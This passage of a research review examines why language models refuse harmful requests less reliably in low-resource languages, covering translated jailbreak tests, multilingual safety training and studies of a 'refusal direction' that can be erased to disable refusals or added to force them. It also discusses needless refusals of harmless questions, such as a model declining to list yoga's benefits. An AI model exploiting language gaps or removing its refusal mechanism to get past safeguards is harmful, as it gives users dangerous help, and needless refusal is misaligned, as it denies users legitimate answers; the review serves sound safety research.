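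### GPT-4 in nine low-resource languages

Shen and colleagues first tested GPT-4 on AdvBench requests machine-translated into nine high-resource languages and nine low-resource ones: Hausa, Igbo, Armenian, Javanese, Kamba, Luo, Maori, Urdu and Halh Mongolian. Their "harmful rate" leaves out irrelevant responses, so it is the share of responses that were unsafe when the model understood the request.

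They found that 30% of GPT-4's relevant responses were harmful in the low-resource languages, compared with under 1% in the high-resource ones. GPT-4's responses were also less often relevant to the request, at 74% compared with nearly 100%. These low-resource figures are averages of the rows in the paper's table, while its introduction gives 35% and 80%. Multiplying the two rates for each language gives a harmful rate of about 22% across all responses in the low-resource languages.

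The Brown team had used the same list of requests in four other low-resource languages and found 64% of understood responses unsafe. The two groups used different translators and judges, so the languages may not explain the whole difference. Javanese is a useful check because MultiJail covers it with human translations. GPT-4's unsafe rate over understood responses in Javanese was about 13% on MultiJail, while Shen and colleagues found 34%. Machine translation may have raised the 34% figure, though MultiJail also uses different requests.

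### Training Llama 2 on translated safety data

To find out whether more safety training would help, the team started with the pretrained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, before any safety training. They translated safety examples from a public Anthropic dataset into other languages, then trained one version of the model with supervised fine-tuning on the good responses. They trained another version further with RLHF, using a reward model trained on translated pairs of responses. The team tested both versions, along with Llama 2 Chat, Meta's finished assistant, in five high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu and Halh Mongolian).

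All figures are percentages, averaged over each group of languages.

| Model | Unsafe rate over understood, high-resource | Unsafe rate over understood, low-resource | Relevant responses, high-resource | Relevant responses, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 77.4 | 80.4 | 33.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.4 | 70.6 | 37.8 | 28.2 |
| RLHF | 66.0 | 78.0 | 33.8 | 23.6 |
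| Llama 2 Chat | 35.6 | 57.0 | 90.8 | 36.8 |

The pretrained model was about equally unsafe in high-resource and low-resource languages. Safety training lowered the rate of unsafe responses in both, but by much more in the high-resource languages, so the gap grew from 3 points to 13 with supervised fine-tuning, 12 with RLHF and 21 in Llama 2 Chat.

The paper overstates the high-resource gains. It reports reductions of 23.0, 14.4 and 44.8 points, but its own rates give 20.0, 11.4 and 41.8. Each reported figure is too high by 3.0 points, the difference between the two starting rates, so the team evidently subtracted from the low-resource starting rate by mistake. The low-resource gains of 9.8, 2.4 and 23.4 points are correct. High-resource languages still gained about twice as much as low-resource ones from supervised fine-tuning and from Meta's training, and nearly five times as much from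 RLHF. Shen and colleagues kept this conclusion in the abstract when the paper appeared in the proceedings of the ACL, a language technology conference, in August 2024.

A more serious problem is that the rates are based on few responses. The pretrained model gave a relevant response to only a quarter to a third of the requests, and the team's own training barely changed that because the data contained only safety examples. Over all responses, supervised fine-tuning lowered the unsafe rate from about 25% to 22% in the high-resource languages and left it at 20% in the low-resource ones. By the same measure, Llama 2 Chat was more unsafe than the pretrained model in the high-resource languages (32%) because it gave relevant responses almost three times as often. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whether training teaches a model to refuse in a given language than of how much harmful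 help people would get.

Llama 2 Chat's harmful response rate in English is also suspiciously high. Shen and colleagues found 30% of its relevant English responses harmful, while Deng and colleagues found 0.6% of its English responses unsafe on MultiJail. The two studies used different requests, but the AdvBench requests that Shen and colleagues used are not known for being hard to refuse, so their judge or set-up probably inflated the rates. The comparison between languages could still be roughly right.

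### Whether the cause lies in pretraining

Shen and colleagues attribute the problem to pretraining. Every language had comparable safety data, so they argue that a shortage of it can't explain the difference. Training the model on Kamba data alone moved its unsafe rate in Kamba from 74% to 75%, while training it on English data alone cut the English rate from 86% to 43%. In their view, a model pretrained on almost no Kamba can't make use of safety examples written in it.

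The reward model's results fit this account. When picking the better of two responses, it was right 63% of the time in the high-resource languages and 49% in the low-resource ones. Guessing would give 50%, so RLHF in low-resource languages such as Hausa or Igbo rewarded the model more or less at random.

Poor translation could also explain these results. The team used one fairly small translation model for the training data, the test requests and the responses. Its output was probably worst in the languages with the least text, so the quality of the data likely varied even though the amount was balanced. If the Kamba translations were garbled, the reward model had little to learn from, however much Kamba it had seen in pretraining. The team lists translation noise and the lack of careful human evaluation as limitations.

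The direct test of the pretraining explanation is weaker than the paper suggests. The team repeated supervised fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with additional pretraining on multilingual translation data. ALMA's unsafe rate was 68.2% in the low-resource languages and 55.0% in the high-resource ones, compared with 70.6% and 57.4% for the ordinary Llama 2. The rate was 2.4 points lower in both groups, so the gap stayed at 13.2 points. The extra pretraining may have been too small to matter, but this result doesn't show that pretraining closes the gap.

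Later work gives each explanation some support. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on safety data from three translation models of increasing size, and the results of the usual training methods varied considerably with the translation model. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, describes a Hindi experiment in which 40,000 carefully filtered translations worked as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. So translation quality matters, at least in languages where decent translation is possible.

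The best evidence for the pretraining explanation comes from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in Swahili. It scored 2.4 out of 10 on ordinary requests and solved 6% of school mathematics problems, compared with 41% for Llama 3.1. Zhao and colleagues' new training method lowered Qwen2.5's failure rate on Swahili requests only from 98% to 92%, though most of those failures were probably invalid responses. The same method cut Llama 3.1's rate from 38% to 11%. Safety training apparently works only when a model already has some basic command of the language.

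More pretraining in a language could also make a model less safe if nobody repeats the safety training afterwards. Lemofouet and colleagues report a 2025 study in which teaching safety-trained models a new language using only harmless data weakened their refusals.

### Giving other languages the English margin

Zhao and colleagues' method, MPO, tries to get around noisy translations by using the model's own behaviour in English as the standard. It relies on the reward gap, the measure of how strongly a model prefers a safe response over an unsafe one. Llama 3.1's reward gap was 1.58 in English but only 0.04 in Bengali and 0.05 in Swahili, where over half of the requests in that test got through. For each training example, MPO minimises

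$$\big(\beta\, g_t - g_{\text{en}}\big)^2$$

where $g_t$ is the current reward gap in the target language and $g_{\text{en}}$ is the gap for the English version of the example, computed on a frozen copy of the original model. When the target language lags behind, training makes the safe response more probable and the unsafe one less so. The squared error also penalises overshooting. The team set $\beta$ to 1 for Llama 3.1 and 1.5 for Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, so for those two the target is two thirds of the English gap. A second term keeps the model's internal activations on English requests close to what they were.

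MPO used the same 700 training pairs as the team's supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The model had written the refusals itself in English, and Google Translate translated them into the other six languages. The table gives Llama 3.1's failure rate on MultiJail in percent, again counting invalid responses as failures.

| Language | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.6 | 12.7 | 6.4 | 2.2 |
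| Chinese | 20.3 | 9.8 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Korean | 52.4 | 31.4 | 15.9 | 4.8 |
| Arabic | 16.8 | 8.6 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Bengali | 49.5 | 31.8 | 22.9 | 12.4 |
| Swahili | 37.8 | 39.4 | 37.1 | 10.8 |
| **Average** | 31.9 | 22.3 | 14.7 | 6.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO did not improve safety in Swahili, which is similar to the Llama 2 result. MPO cut Swahili's gap with English from 23 points to 9 and Bengali's from 35 to 10. It helped Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 less, lowering Gemma 2's average from 11.0% to 6.8% and Qwen2.5's from 37.6% to 30.3%.

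Zhao and colleagues credit the improvement to matching the English gap example by example, but one of their own checks suggests that the size of the target matters more. When they replaced the English gap with a fixed target of 1.58, the average gap in the English training data, the failure rate was 5.1%, compared with 6.0% for MPO. General quality was 5.17 out of 10, the same as before training and slightly below MPO's 5.25. Targets of 2 and above mostly lowered the failure rate further, but general quality fell well below its starting point.

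The choice of reference language mattered much more. Using Llama 3.1's Bengali gap as the standard for every language raised the average failure rate to 58%. For Qwen2.5, Chinese was a better standard than English, with a failure rate of 30% against 36%. This fits the earlier evidence that Qwen2.5's preference for safe responses is about as strong in Chinese as in English.

Even with an average of 6%, the rate in the weakest languages is five times the rate in English. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, recommend reporting the worst language alongside the average. They recalculated XSafety's results this way and found that ChatGPT was safer than PaLM 2 on average but less safe in its weakest language than PaLM 2 was in its own. MPO reduced Llama 3.1's worst-language rate from 52% (Korean) to 12% (Bengali), but left Qwen2.5's at 92% (Swahili).

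### How many languages the training data must cover

Neither MPO nor Shen and colleagues' experiment shows whether developers need safety data in every language. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested this with RefusEU, a set of harmful requests generated separately in twelve European languages, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. They used DPO to retrain their two Llama 3.1 models, which lacked the refusal direction (the internal signal that drives refusal), on English alone and on several mixtures of languages. The table gives unsafe rates in percent, averaged over the six languages they call high-resource and over the six they call low-resource.

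| Training data | Pairs | 8B, high | 8B, low | 70B, high | 70B, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals disabled) | 0 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Meta's original model | – | 2.0 | 18.5 | 1.6 | 4.4 |

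With the 70-billion-parameter model, training in all twelve languages nearly closed the gap. The unsafe rate in Slovenian fell to 1.5%, from almost 20% after English-only training. The paper concludes that English-only training isn't enough and describes the all-language mixture as the safest for both models, but the smaller model's average unsafe rate across the twelve languages was lower after English-only training (2.5%) than after training in all twelve (3.5%). The comparison also can't separate the effect of adding languages from the effect of adding data, because the full set is twelve times as large as the English one.

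The team then retrained the smaller model on one language at a time. English data gave the lowest average unsafe rate (2.5%), followed by French (3.5%), and Latvian data gave the highest (about 21%). Even on Latvian requests, the model trained on Latvian was unsafe 8% of the time, compared with 6% for the model trained on English. In seven of the eleven other languages, English data worked better than data in the language itself.

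After English-only training, however, the smaller model often stopped answering in the user's language. The share of responses in the right language fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in English counts as safe even if the user can't read it, so part of the apparent carry-over may be the model refusing in English.

The RefusEU results also come from a favourable test. The test requests came from the same generation process as the training requests, and all twelve languages are European, with far more text online than Kamba or Igbo. Closing the gap in Slovenian is therefore weak evidence that the same training would close it in Hausa.

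Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, looked for the parts of a model that refusals in different languages share, and trained only those. In each language, they found the neurons (the model's individual processing units) that contributed most to refusing harmful requests, and excluded those that mattered as much for ordinary requests. They then linked two neurons in neighbouring layers if they tended to be active together or if changing the earlier one changed the later one. They call these links safety pathways, and the shared pathways are those that appear in both English and another language.

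To check that the shared pathways matter, the team replaced the activity of the neurons in them with its average on harmless requests. Qwen3's failure rate on AdvBench outside English rose from 33% to 92%, and Llama 3.1's rose from 31% to 53%. Disabling an equal number of random links had almost no effect. This is good evidence that refusal in other languages depends on pathways that English refusal also uses.

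Miao and colleagues trained only the parameters linked to the English pathways, under 1% of the model, on English safety data and its translations. Averaged over English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili, Llama 3.1's failure rate on MultiJail fell from 34.9% to 4.6%, compared with 6.2% for MPO. Most of the advantage came from Swahili, at 5.7% against MPO's 10.8%, and Bengali barely differed. The MPO figures match Zhao and colleagues' published figures to the second decimal place, so Miao and colleagues probably copied them. If so, the two averages come from separate experiments, and a gap of under two points between them means little.

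Two further tests help show how much translated data a developer needs. When the team left a language out of training, Gemma 2 still improved in it, and its average MultiJail failure rate across five left-out languages fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. Training on English data alone cut Gemma 2's average rate across English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili from 12.3% to 3.9%, compared with 2.3% when the translations were included.

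Training Qwen3 on English data alone left its MultiJail rate at 23.4%, while adding translations brought it down to 8.3%. The rate before training is unclear, because the paper seems to have swapped Qwen3's scores on the two benchmarks in some of its tables. It was either 15%, in which case English-only training made the model worse, or 23%, in which case it changed little. Either way, Qwen3 needed data in the other languages and Gemma 2 mostly didn't, so how well English training transfers to other languages seems to depend on the model.

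### The cost in needless refusals

A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on MultiJail. Training sets such as RefusEU and MPO's contain only harmful requests, so nothing in them teaches a model when not to refuse. Most of the studies checked general ability but did not count refusals of harmless requests:

| Training | What the researchers measured | Result | Refusals of harmless requests |
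|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning | Answers to general questions, out of 10 | 4.8 to 5.0, or to 4.3 when all parameters were trained | Not measured |
| MPO, Llama 3.1 | The same kind of test, in seven languages | 5.17 to 5.25 | Not measured |
| RefusEU | Knowledge test, fluency, language of the answer | Knowledge nearly unchanged; weaker writing in low-resource languages | Not measured |
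| Miao and colleagues | Refusals of harmless questions, knowledge, mathematics | Knowledge and mathematics nearly unchanged | Down in two models, up in one |

The general tests suggest that MPO did not make Llama 3.1 refuse ordinary questions. Such refusals would have lowered its score, but its score on school mathematics rose slightly, from 52% to 55.5%. But tests of ordinary questions won't detect refusals of harmless questions that contain an alarming word, such as questions about medicines or crime fiction, where needless refusals are most likely.

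Miao and colleagues are the exception. They used XSTest, which has 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous. After their training, Gemma 2's refusal rate on these questions fell from 0.8% to 0.4%, and Llama 3.1's fell from 6.4% to 4.0%. Qwen3's rose from 1.6% to 5.6%, or from 4 refusals to 14, a larger increase than chance would usually produce. Refusals on a multilingual knowledge test stayed below 0.6% for every model.

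However, XSTest was written in English, and the multilingual knowledge test consists of ordinary exam questions. Neither measures how often a retrained model refuses a harmless question that sounds alarming in Bengali or Swahili, where its grasp of context is weakest. Retraining might protect speakers of these languages from harmful answers but also deny them an unknown number of useful ones.

### Why detoxification carries over more easily

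Training a model not to produce toxic text seems to carry over to other languages more easily than training it to refuse. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* describes DPO on about 24,600 English pairs, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of a text. The researchers then had the models continue text openings in 17 languages, 25 times each, and measured how often at least one continuation was toxic, averaged over the languages.

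| Model | Before | After English-only training |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3B) | 46.8 | 3.9 |
| BLOOM (1.7B) | 45.6 | 6.3 |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | 49.2 | 14.5 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 55.5 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 64.2 | 20.1 |
| Aya-23 (8B) | 56.8 | 23.2 |

The effect was smaller in the larger models, probably because the researchers adjusted under 2% of those models' parameters but all of the parameters in the two smallest.

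Shen and colleagues started from the pretrained Llama 2 7B, so the contrast is fairly direct. Their English-only supervised fine-tuning halved the unsafe rate in English but lowered the average for the other four high-resource languages only from 75% to 71%, and the French rate rose. The low-resource average stayed at about 80%. (The paper reports 81.6% after training, but the five rates behind that figure average 79.6%.) English-only RLHF did little better outside English.

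The detoxification researchers attribute their result to neurons they found that respond to toxic openings, and make toxic words more likely, in many languages. English training made these neurons less active, and because the model uses the same neurons in languages such as Korean and Russian, toxic text became rarer in those languages too.

Refusing harmful requests is probably harder for a model than avoiding insults. It can avoid insults by suppressing certain words, without understanding what the user wants. To refuse, it has to recognise that a request is harmful, sometimes when nothing in the wording is offensive, and then switch to a different kind of response. If it doesn't recognise the harm in a Hausa request, its English safety training won't help. Neither group tested this explanation, which is inferred from the two sets of results, but it fits the finding that shared neurons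 for toxic words were enough for training against toxic output to carry over between languages.

The measurements may also exaggerate the contrast. A dull or garbled continuation counts as non-toxic, so detoxification can appear to succeed when the text has very little content. Shen and colleagues exclude irrelevant responses, so garbled text doesn't count as safe in their study. Detoxification did reduce quality somewhat. Every model's text became less predictable to a separate language model used to judge fluency, and the larger models' continuations became less varied.

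The contrast has also shrunk since 2024. English-only refusal training carried over well to other languages in Krasnodębska and colleagues' smaller Llama and in Miao and colleagues' Gemma 2. Both models already had extensive safety training, while Shen and colleagues' Llama 2 did not, which may explain the difference. A fair comparison would train one pretrained model on each task with the same method and the same number of English pairs, then test both behaviours in the same languages.

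## What happens inside a model when it fails to refuse

Tests like those of the Brown team can't show whether a model that answers a harmful request in Hausa missed the harm or recognised it and answered anyway. Researchers can investigate further with open models, whose published parameters let anyone run them and record their activations. They have traced much of refusal to a single pattern in those activations, called the refusal direction. In languages where a model refuses reliably, the pattern is much the same as in English. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 disagree about what happens to it in languages such as Amharic and Tajik.

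### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the activations just after the end of each instruction, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x)$$

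Here $H$ is the set of harmful instructions, $N$ is the set of harmless ones, and $h(x)$ is the activation for instruction $x$ at one layer. The result $r$ is a list of numbers, as long as the activation, that describes which way activations move when an instruction is harmful. The team computed a candidate $r$ for each layer and kept the one that controlled refusal best on a small set of other instructions.

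To test whether the direction causes refusal, the team added it to the models' activations as the models responded to 100 harmless instructions, and they started refusing. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Erasing the direction had the opposite effect, so it appears to cause refusal and not just accompany it.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers instead of several thousand. Harmful requests in English average (5, 3) and harmless ones (1, 0). The refusal direction is the difference, (4, 3). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives (0.8, 0.6). A request's score is 0.8 times its first number plus 0.6 times its second. The average harmful request scores 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.8, and the average harmless one scores 0.8. Suppose the model refuses any request that scores above 3.

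In another language, harmless requests also average (1, 0), but harmful ones average only (2.6, 1.2). The difference, (1.6, 1.2), points the same way as in English but is 40% as long. The average harmful request scores 2.8, so the model answers it. Adding one unit of the direction raises the score to 3.8, and the model refuses. The average harmless request rises from 0.8 to 1.8, and the model still answers it.

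The averages don't show how much individual requests vary. If every request in this language scored within half a point of its group's average, a lower threshold of 1.8 would separate the groups perfectly. If scores varied by two points either way, the groups would overlap and no threshold would separate them. Much of the disagreement between the studies is about which case describes real models.

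Treating refusal as a single direction is also a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differ. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals made because the model lacks an ability or needs more information. However, adding any of these directions had much the same effect.

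### One direction in fourteen languages

Wang and colleagues asked whether the direction is the same outside English. They built a test set called PolyRefuse, which is also the source of their Chinese figures. Its harmful requests come from AdvBench and two other public lists, and its harmless ones come from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They translated all the requests into 13 languages with Google Translate.

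Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful requests in English and 82.9% in Yoruba, which has about 47 million native speakers, mostly in Nigeria. It complied much more often in Japanese (25.0%) and Korean (29.2%) than in Polish (9.1%), although there is a lot of Japanese text online.

The team then computed a refusal direction for each language and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for directions at right angles. The directions were nearly parallel at the layers where they had the most effect on refusal. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B's activations cut its compliance to zero in most languages, and the German and Thai directions worked about as well. In Yoruba, adding the English direction only halved compliance, to 28%.

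One step in the method probably favours this result. Before computing a language's direction, the team discarded harmful requests that the model showed no sign of refusing. The directions therefore come from requests the model already treated as harmful, which are the most likely to look alike across languages.

If the mechanism is shared, something else must explain the compliance. Wang and colleagues propose that models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which compares two average distances for each request:

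$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

Here $a$ is the distance from the request's activation to other activations of its own kind, and $b$ is the distance to activations of the other kind. A score near 1 means the two kinds form tight, distant clusters, and a score near 0 means the clusters overlap. The table gives compliance in percent and the average silhouette score for the five languages the team focused on.

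| Language | Llama 3.1 8B, complied | Separation | Qwen2.5 7B, complied | Separation | Gemma 2 9B, complied | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 0.50 | 9.6 | 0.39 | 0.4 | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5 | 0.22 | 13.5 | 0.24 | 1.4 | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 0.23 | 14.9 | 0.20 | 3.1 | 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 0.24 | 21.0 | 0.21 | 4.5 | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 0.32 | 74.0 | 0.29 | 56.6 | 0.23 |

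English has the clearest separation between harmful and harmless requests in all three models. In Gemma 2, compliance rises at each step as separation falls, which fits the explanation perfectly. The other two models fit it badly. In both, Yoruba has the second-best separation but by far the highest compliance. In Llama, German has the worst separation but a compliance rate close to that of English. The team attributes Yoruba's score to harmful requests that form a compact cluster without lying far from the harmless ones. That may be right, but then the score doesn't measure what matters for refusal.

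The team's other evidence is stronger. The activations for harmful requests that the models had answered lay between those for refused requests and those for harmless ones. When the researchers shifted these activations towards the refused group, compliance fell from 100% to 25% or less for every model in all six languages tested, which did not include Yoruba. In languages such as Thai and Korean, then, the mechanism for refusing seems to be in place, but some harmful requests don't push the activations far enough to trigger it.

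### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among the 14. Ivanova, who works in the same research group at Munich, added three more and repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5 14B, publishing the results in October 2026. The added languages were Belarusian, which is close to Russian, Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia, and Tajik, a close relative of Persian written in Cyrillic. Compliance is in percent, and classes are from Joshi and colleagues, where 5 means the most data.

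| Language | Class | Complied | Separation | Complied after adding the English direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 4.9 | 0.356 | – |
| Belarusian | 3 | 24.7 | 0.169 | 1 |
| Yoruba | 2 | 61.5 | 0.085 | – |
| Tajik | 1 | 92.0 | 0.065 | 43 |
| Bashkir | 1 | 87.9 | 0.046 | 41 |

Here compliance varies with separation, except in Tajik and Bashkir, which differ little from each other on either measure. Yoruba's score of 0.085 is less than a third of the 0.29 that Wang and colleagues found in the smaller Qwen2.5 model, although English scores about the same in both models. The silhouette score evidently depends considerably on the model and the layer where researchers measure it.

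Adding the English direction restored refusal almost completely in Belarusian, but in Bashkir and Tajik the model still complied with more than 40% of the requests. The Belarusian direction was close to the English one, while the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to it (a cosine of about −0.01) at the layer where the English direction works best. The Bashkir direction came closest to the English one in later layers and the Tajik direction in earlier ones, so some of the signal may be in layers that the English direction misses. Directions that Ivanova computed from Bashkir or Tajik requests did not reliably control refusal in any of the four languages she compared, including their own.

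These results limit the claim of universality in the title of Wang and colleagues' paper. The refusal direction is common to languages in which the model already refuses most harmful requests, and Belarusian is close enough to be included. In a language where the model answers nine out of ten harmful requests, there are few refusals from which to compute a direction, and the English direction works only partly. The Munich team had warned that their findings might not extend to languages with extremely little data.

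Training data in related languages may also affect how reliably a model refuses. Belarusian shares its alphabet and much of its vocabulary with Russian, in which Qwen2.5 7B refuses as reliably as in English. Tajik speakers can largely understand Persian, but the two languages use different scripts, and because models process text in small pieces, Persian data may help little with Tajik. Ivanova did not test this explanation.

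Her compliance rates count every response that is not a refusal, so they include garbled text. That makes little difference in English but could matter a lot in Bashkir. Even in Belarusian, a narrower measure of harmful answers gave 16% instead of 24.7%. She also used machine translation and checked the results through her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, but was least confident about Bashkir.

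Neither Munich study counted how many harmless requests the models refused after the researchers added the direction. Adding it can make a model refuse anything, as the yoga example shows. The fall in compliance therefore shows that the model can still produce refusals in Belarusian, but not that it can tell which Belarusian requests it should refuse.

### Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues reached a bleaker conclusion about four African languages in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (August 2026). They used Google Translate to translate Do-Not-Answer, an English list of questions that a responsible model should decline. Native speakers among the paper's authors corrected the translations, then rewrote each question the way people in their community would naturally put it. The resulting dataset, LoDNA, pairs a literal version of each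 question with a localised one, which addresses a weakness of every translated test in this field.

The team did not mainly judge responses. They computed the difference between harmful and harmless averages in each language, $r_\ell$, and asked how much of the English direction it contained:

$$\text{retained signal} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} \times 100\%$$

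A language that matched English exactly would score 100%. The second language in the invented example would score 40%, because its direction is parallel to the English one but shorter. A negative score means harmful requests move the activations away from refusal. The table gives the retained signal in percent at layer 16 of each model, with the literal version first.

| Language | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
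|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7 / 2.4 | 5.8 / 4.9 | 8.6 / 6.6 |
| Hausa | −0.6 / −2.9 | −1.6 / −3.7 | 1.0 / −2.2 |
| Amharic | 2.1 / 1.9 | −7.4 / −7.6 | −1.2 / 0.5 |
| Swahili | −7.4 / −7.7 | 27.3 / 27.7 | −1.1 / −2.3 |

Swahili in Llama 3.1 is the only case that keeps more than a tenth of the English signal, and half of the 24 values are negative. Localising a question never made a difference of more than about three points.

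The choice of harmless prompts weakens this apparently strong evidence against a shared mechanism. Wang and colleagues used translations of the same harmless instructions in every language. Oppong and colleagues took theirs from a different dataset in nearly every case, including a collection of parallel English and Twi text for Twi. The difference between the harmful and harmless averages in Twi therefore also reflects differences in topic, style and source unrelated to harm. These differences would pull the direction away from the English one even in a model that refused perfectly in Twi.

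The same choice explains part of the close match between literal and localised questions, whose directions had cosines of 0.95 or more. Both calculations subtract the same harmless average, so any quirk in that average affects both directions. Running the test on Spanish, with harmless prompts from yet another source, would have shown how much of the loss comes from the data. The team says that no suitable control language exists among models of this size, but Llama 3.1 8B complied with only 2.4% of the Munich requests in Spanish.

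The behavioural evidence in the paper is also hard to interpret. The team estimated the probability that a model would begin with a stock refusal phrase, in English or the user's language, and got an average of about 1%. This measure misses refusals phrased differently, so the true rate must be higher. Native speakers who read the responses found repetition, corrupted script and replies in the wrong language. Qwen2.5 mistook one Twi question for Wolof and replied in French. The paper cites a Swahili reply from Mistral as a clear case of a model understanding a request and complying, but the note printed beside that reply describes only limited understanding. Many of these failures are invalid responses, which provide little evidence about refusal.

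The authors describe their evidence as correlational. They did not add the English direction and see whether refusals returned.

### Whether the model recognises the harm

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, ran that experiment in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They disputed the idea that models fail to refuse because they separate harmful from harmless requests too poorly. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and used the same three models as the main Munich tests. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. Qwen2.5 7B refused 4.4% in Amharic.

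They then computed one direction from ten high-resource languages and scored every request against it, as in the invented example. To measure separation they used the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one:

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{harmful}}) > s(x_{\text{harmless}})\big)$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Most languages were above 0.85, including several in which the model refused less than half of the harmful requests. But the scores of harmful requests had shifted down, so they were less likely to reach the range where the model refuses. Adding the direction brought refusals back, and the low-resource languages needed more of it. In terms of the invented example, these models have a threshold in the wrong place.

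This conflicts less with the Munich results than it seems to. The silhouette score uses every dimension of the activation, most of which have nothing to do with harm, while the AUC measures separation along one line. Two groups can be almost perfectly separated along that line and still overlap in the other several thousand dimensions. The single line is more useful for predicting refusal.

The Abu Dhabi result conflicts sharply with that of Oppong and colleagues, who tested Amharic and Swahili on two of the same models and found almost none of the English signal except in one case. The Abu Dhabi result deserves more weight because its harmful and harmless requests come from the same sources in every language and the team chose the best layer for each model. Both studies found that Llama 3.1 kept far more of the English signal in Swahili than in Amharic. The model also refused far more harmful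 requests in Swahili (38.6% against 9.8%).

The Abu Dhabi study has a weakness that it shares with the Munich ones. AdvBench requests and Alpaca instructions differ in more than harmfulness, and Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, found that their length alone separates them with an AUC of 0.69. A model might therefore seem to recognise harm when it has only picked up differences in style. Balani and Panda, who work at the Birla Institute of Technology and Science in India, trained a simple classifier on English activations and applied it, unchanged, to nine other languages. They tried it first on AdvBench against Alpaca, and then on XSTest, whose harmless questions sound dangerous and come with 200 truly harmful counterparts. These are AUCs for Qwen2.5 7B:

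| Language | Harmless requests plainly harmless | Harmless requests that sound dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Chinese | 0.999 | 0.964 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

On the easy comparison, the classifier is almost perfect in every language, much as Aziz and colleagues found. On the hard one, it remains accurate in French and Chinese, is much less accurate in Telugu and Swahili, and is barely better than chance in Amharic. A second model, Aya Expanse 8B, gave similar results. The most likely explanation is that in Amharic the model detects that a request is about something alarming but not what the person wants. That may be enough to distinguish a request about a crime from a request for a recipe, but a model that refused on that basis would also refuse many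 harmless questions.

Translation could still account for part of the drop. Many of XSTest's harmless questions depend on English double meanings, such as "killing" a computer program, and a translator that picks the wrong sense makes the question sound violent. Balani and Panda checked translation quality by translating the prompts back into English. Telugu and Vietnamese scored about the same, but AUC fell by 0.21 for Telugu and 0.02 for Vietnamese. But the check used the same small translation model in both directions, so a mistranslated word could still turn back into the right English one.

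They also looked at how the models split text. Qwen2.5 breaks Telugu into about eight pieces for every English word and Chinese into about one, and languages split more finely tended to have larger drops. Hindi is an exception, with about as many pieces as Amharic but a much smaller drop. Once the researchers controlled for both translation quality and splitting, a language's resource level no longer reliably predicted the drop. Nine languages are too few to tell which of these factors matters most.

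Recognition is not the whole problem either. Aziz and colleagues built a repair that uses a small classifier, adjusted with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language, and adds the refusal direction when the classifier flags a request. In the six low-resource languages, it raised refusals of harmful requests from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from about 10% to 12.7%. The researchers then examined the harmful requests that still got through:

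| Model | Classifier missed the harm | Classifier flagged it, but the model still did not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 93.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.2% | 67.8% |

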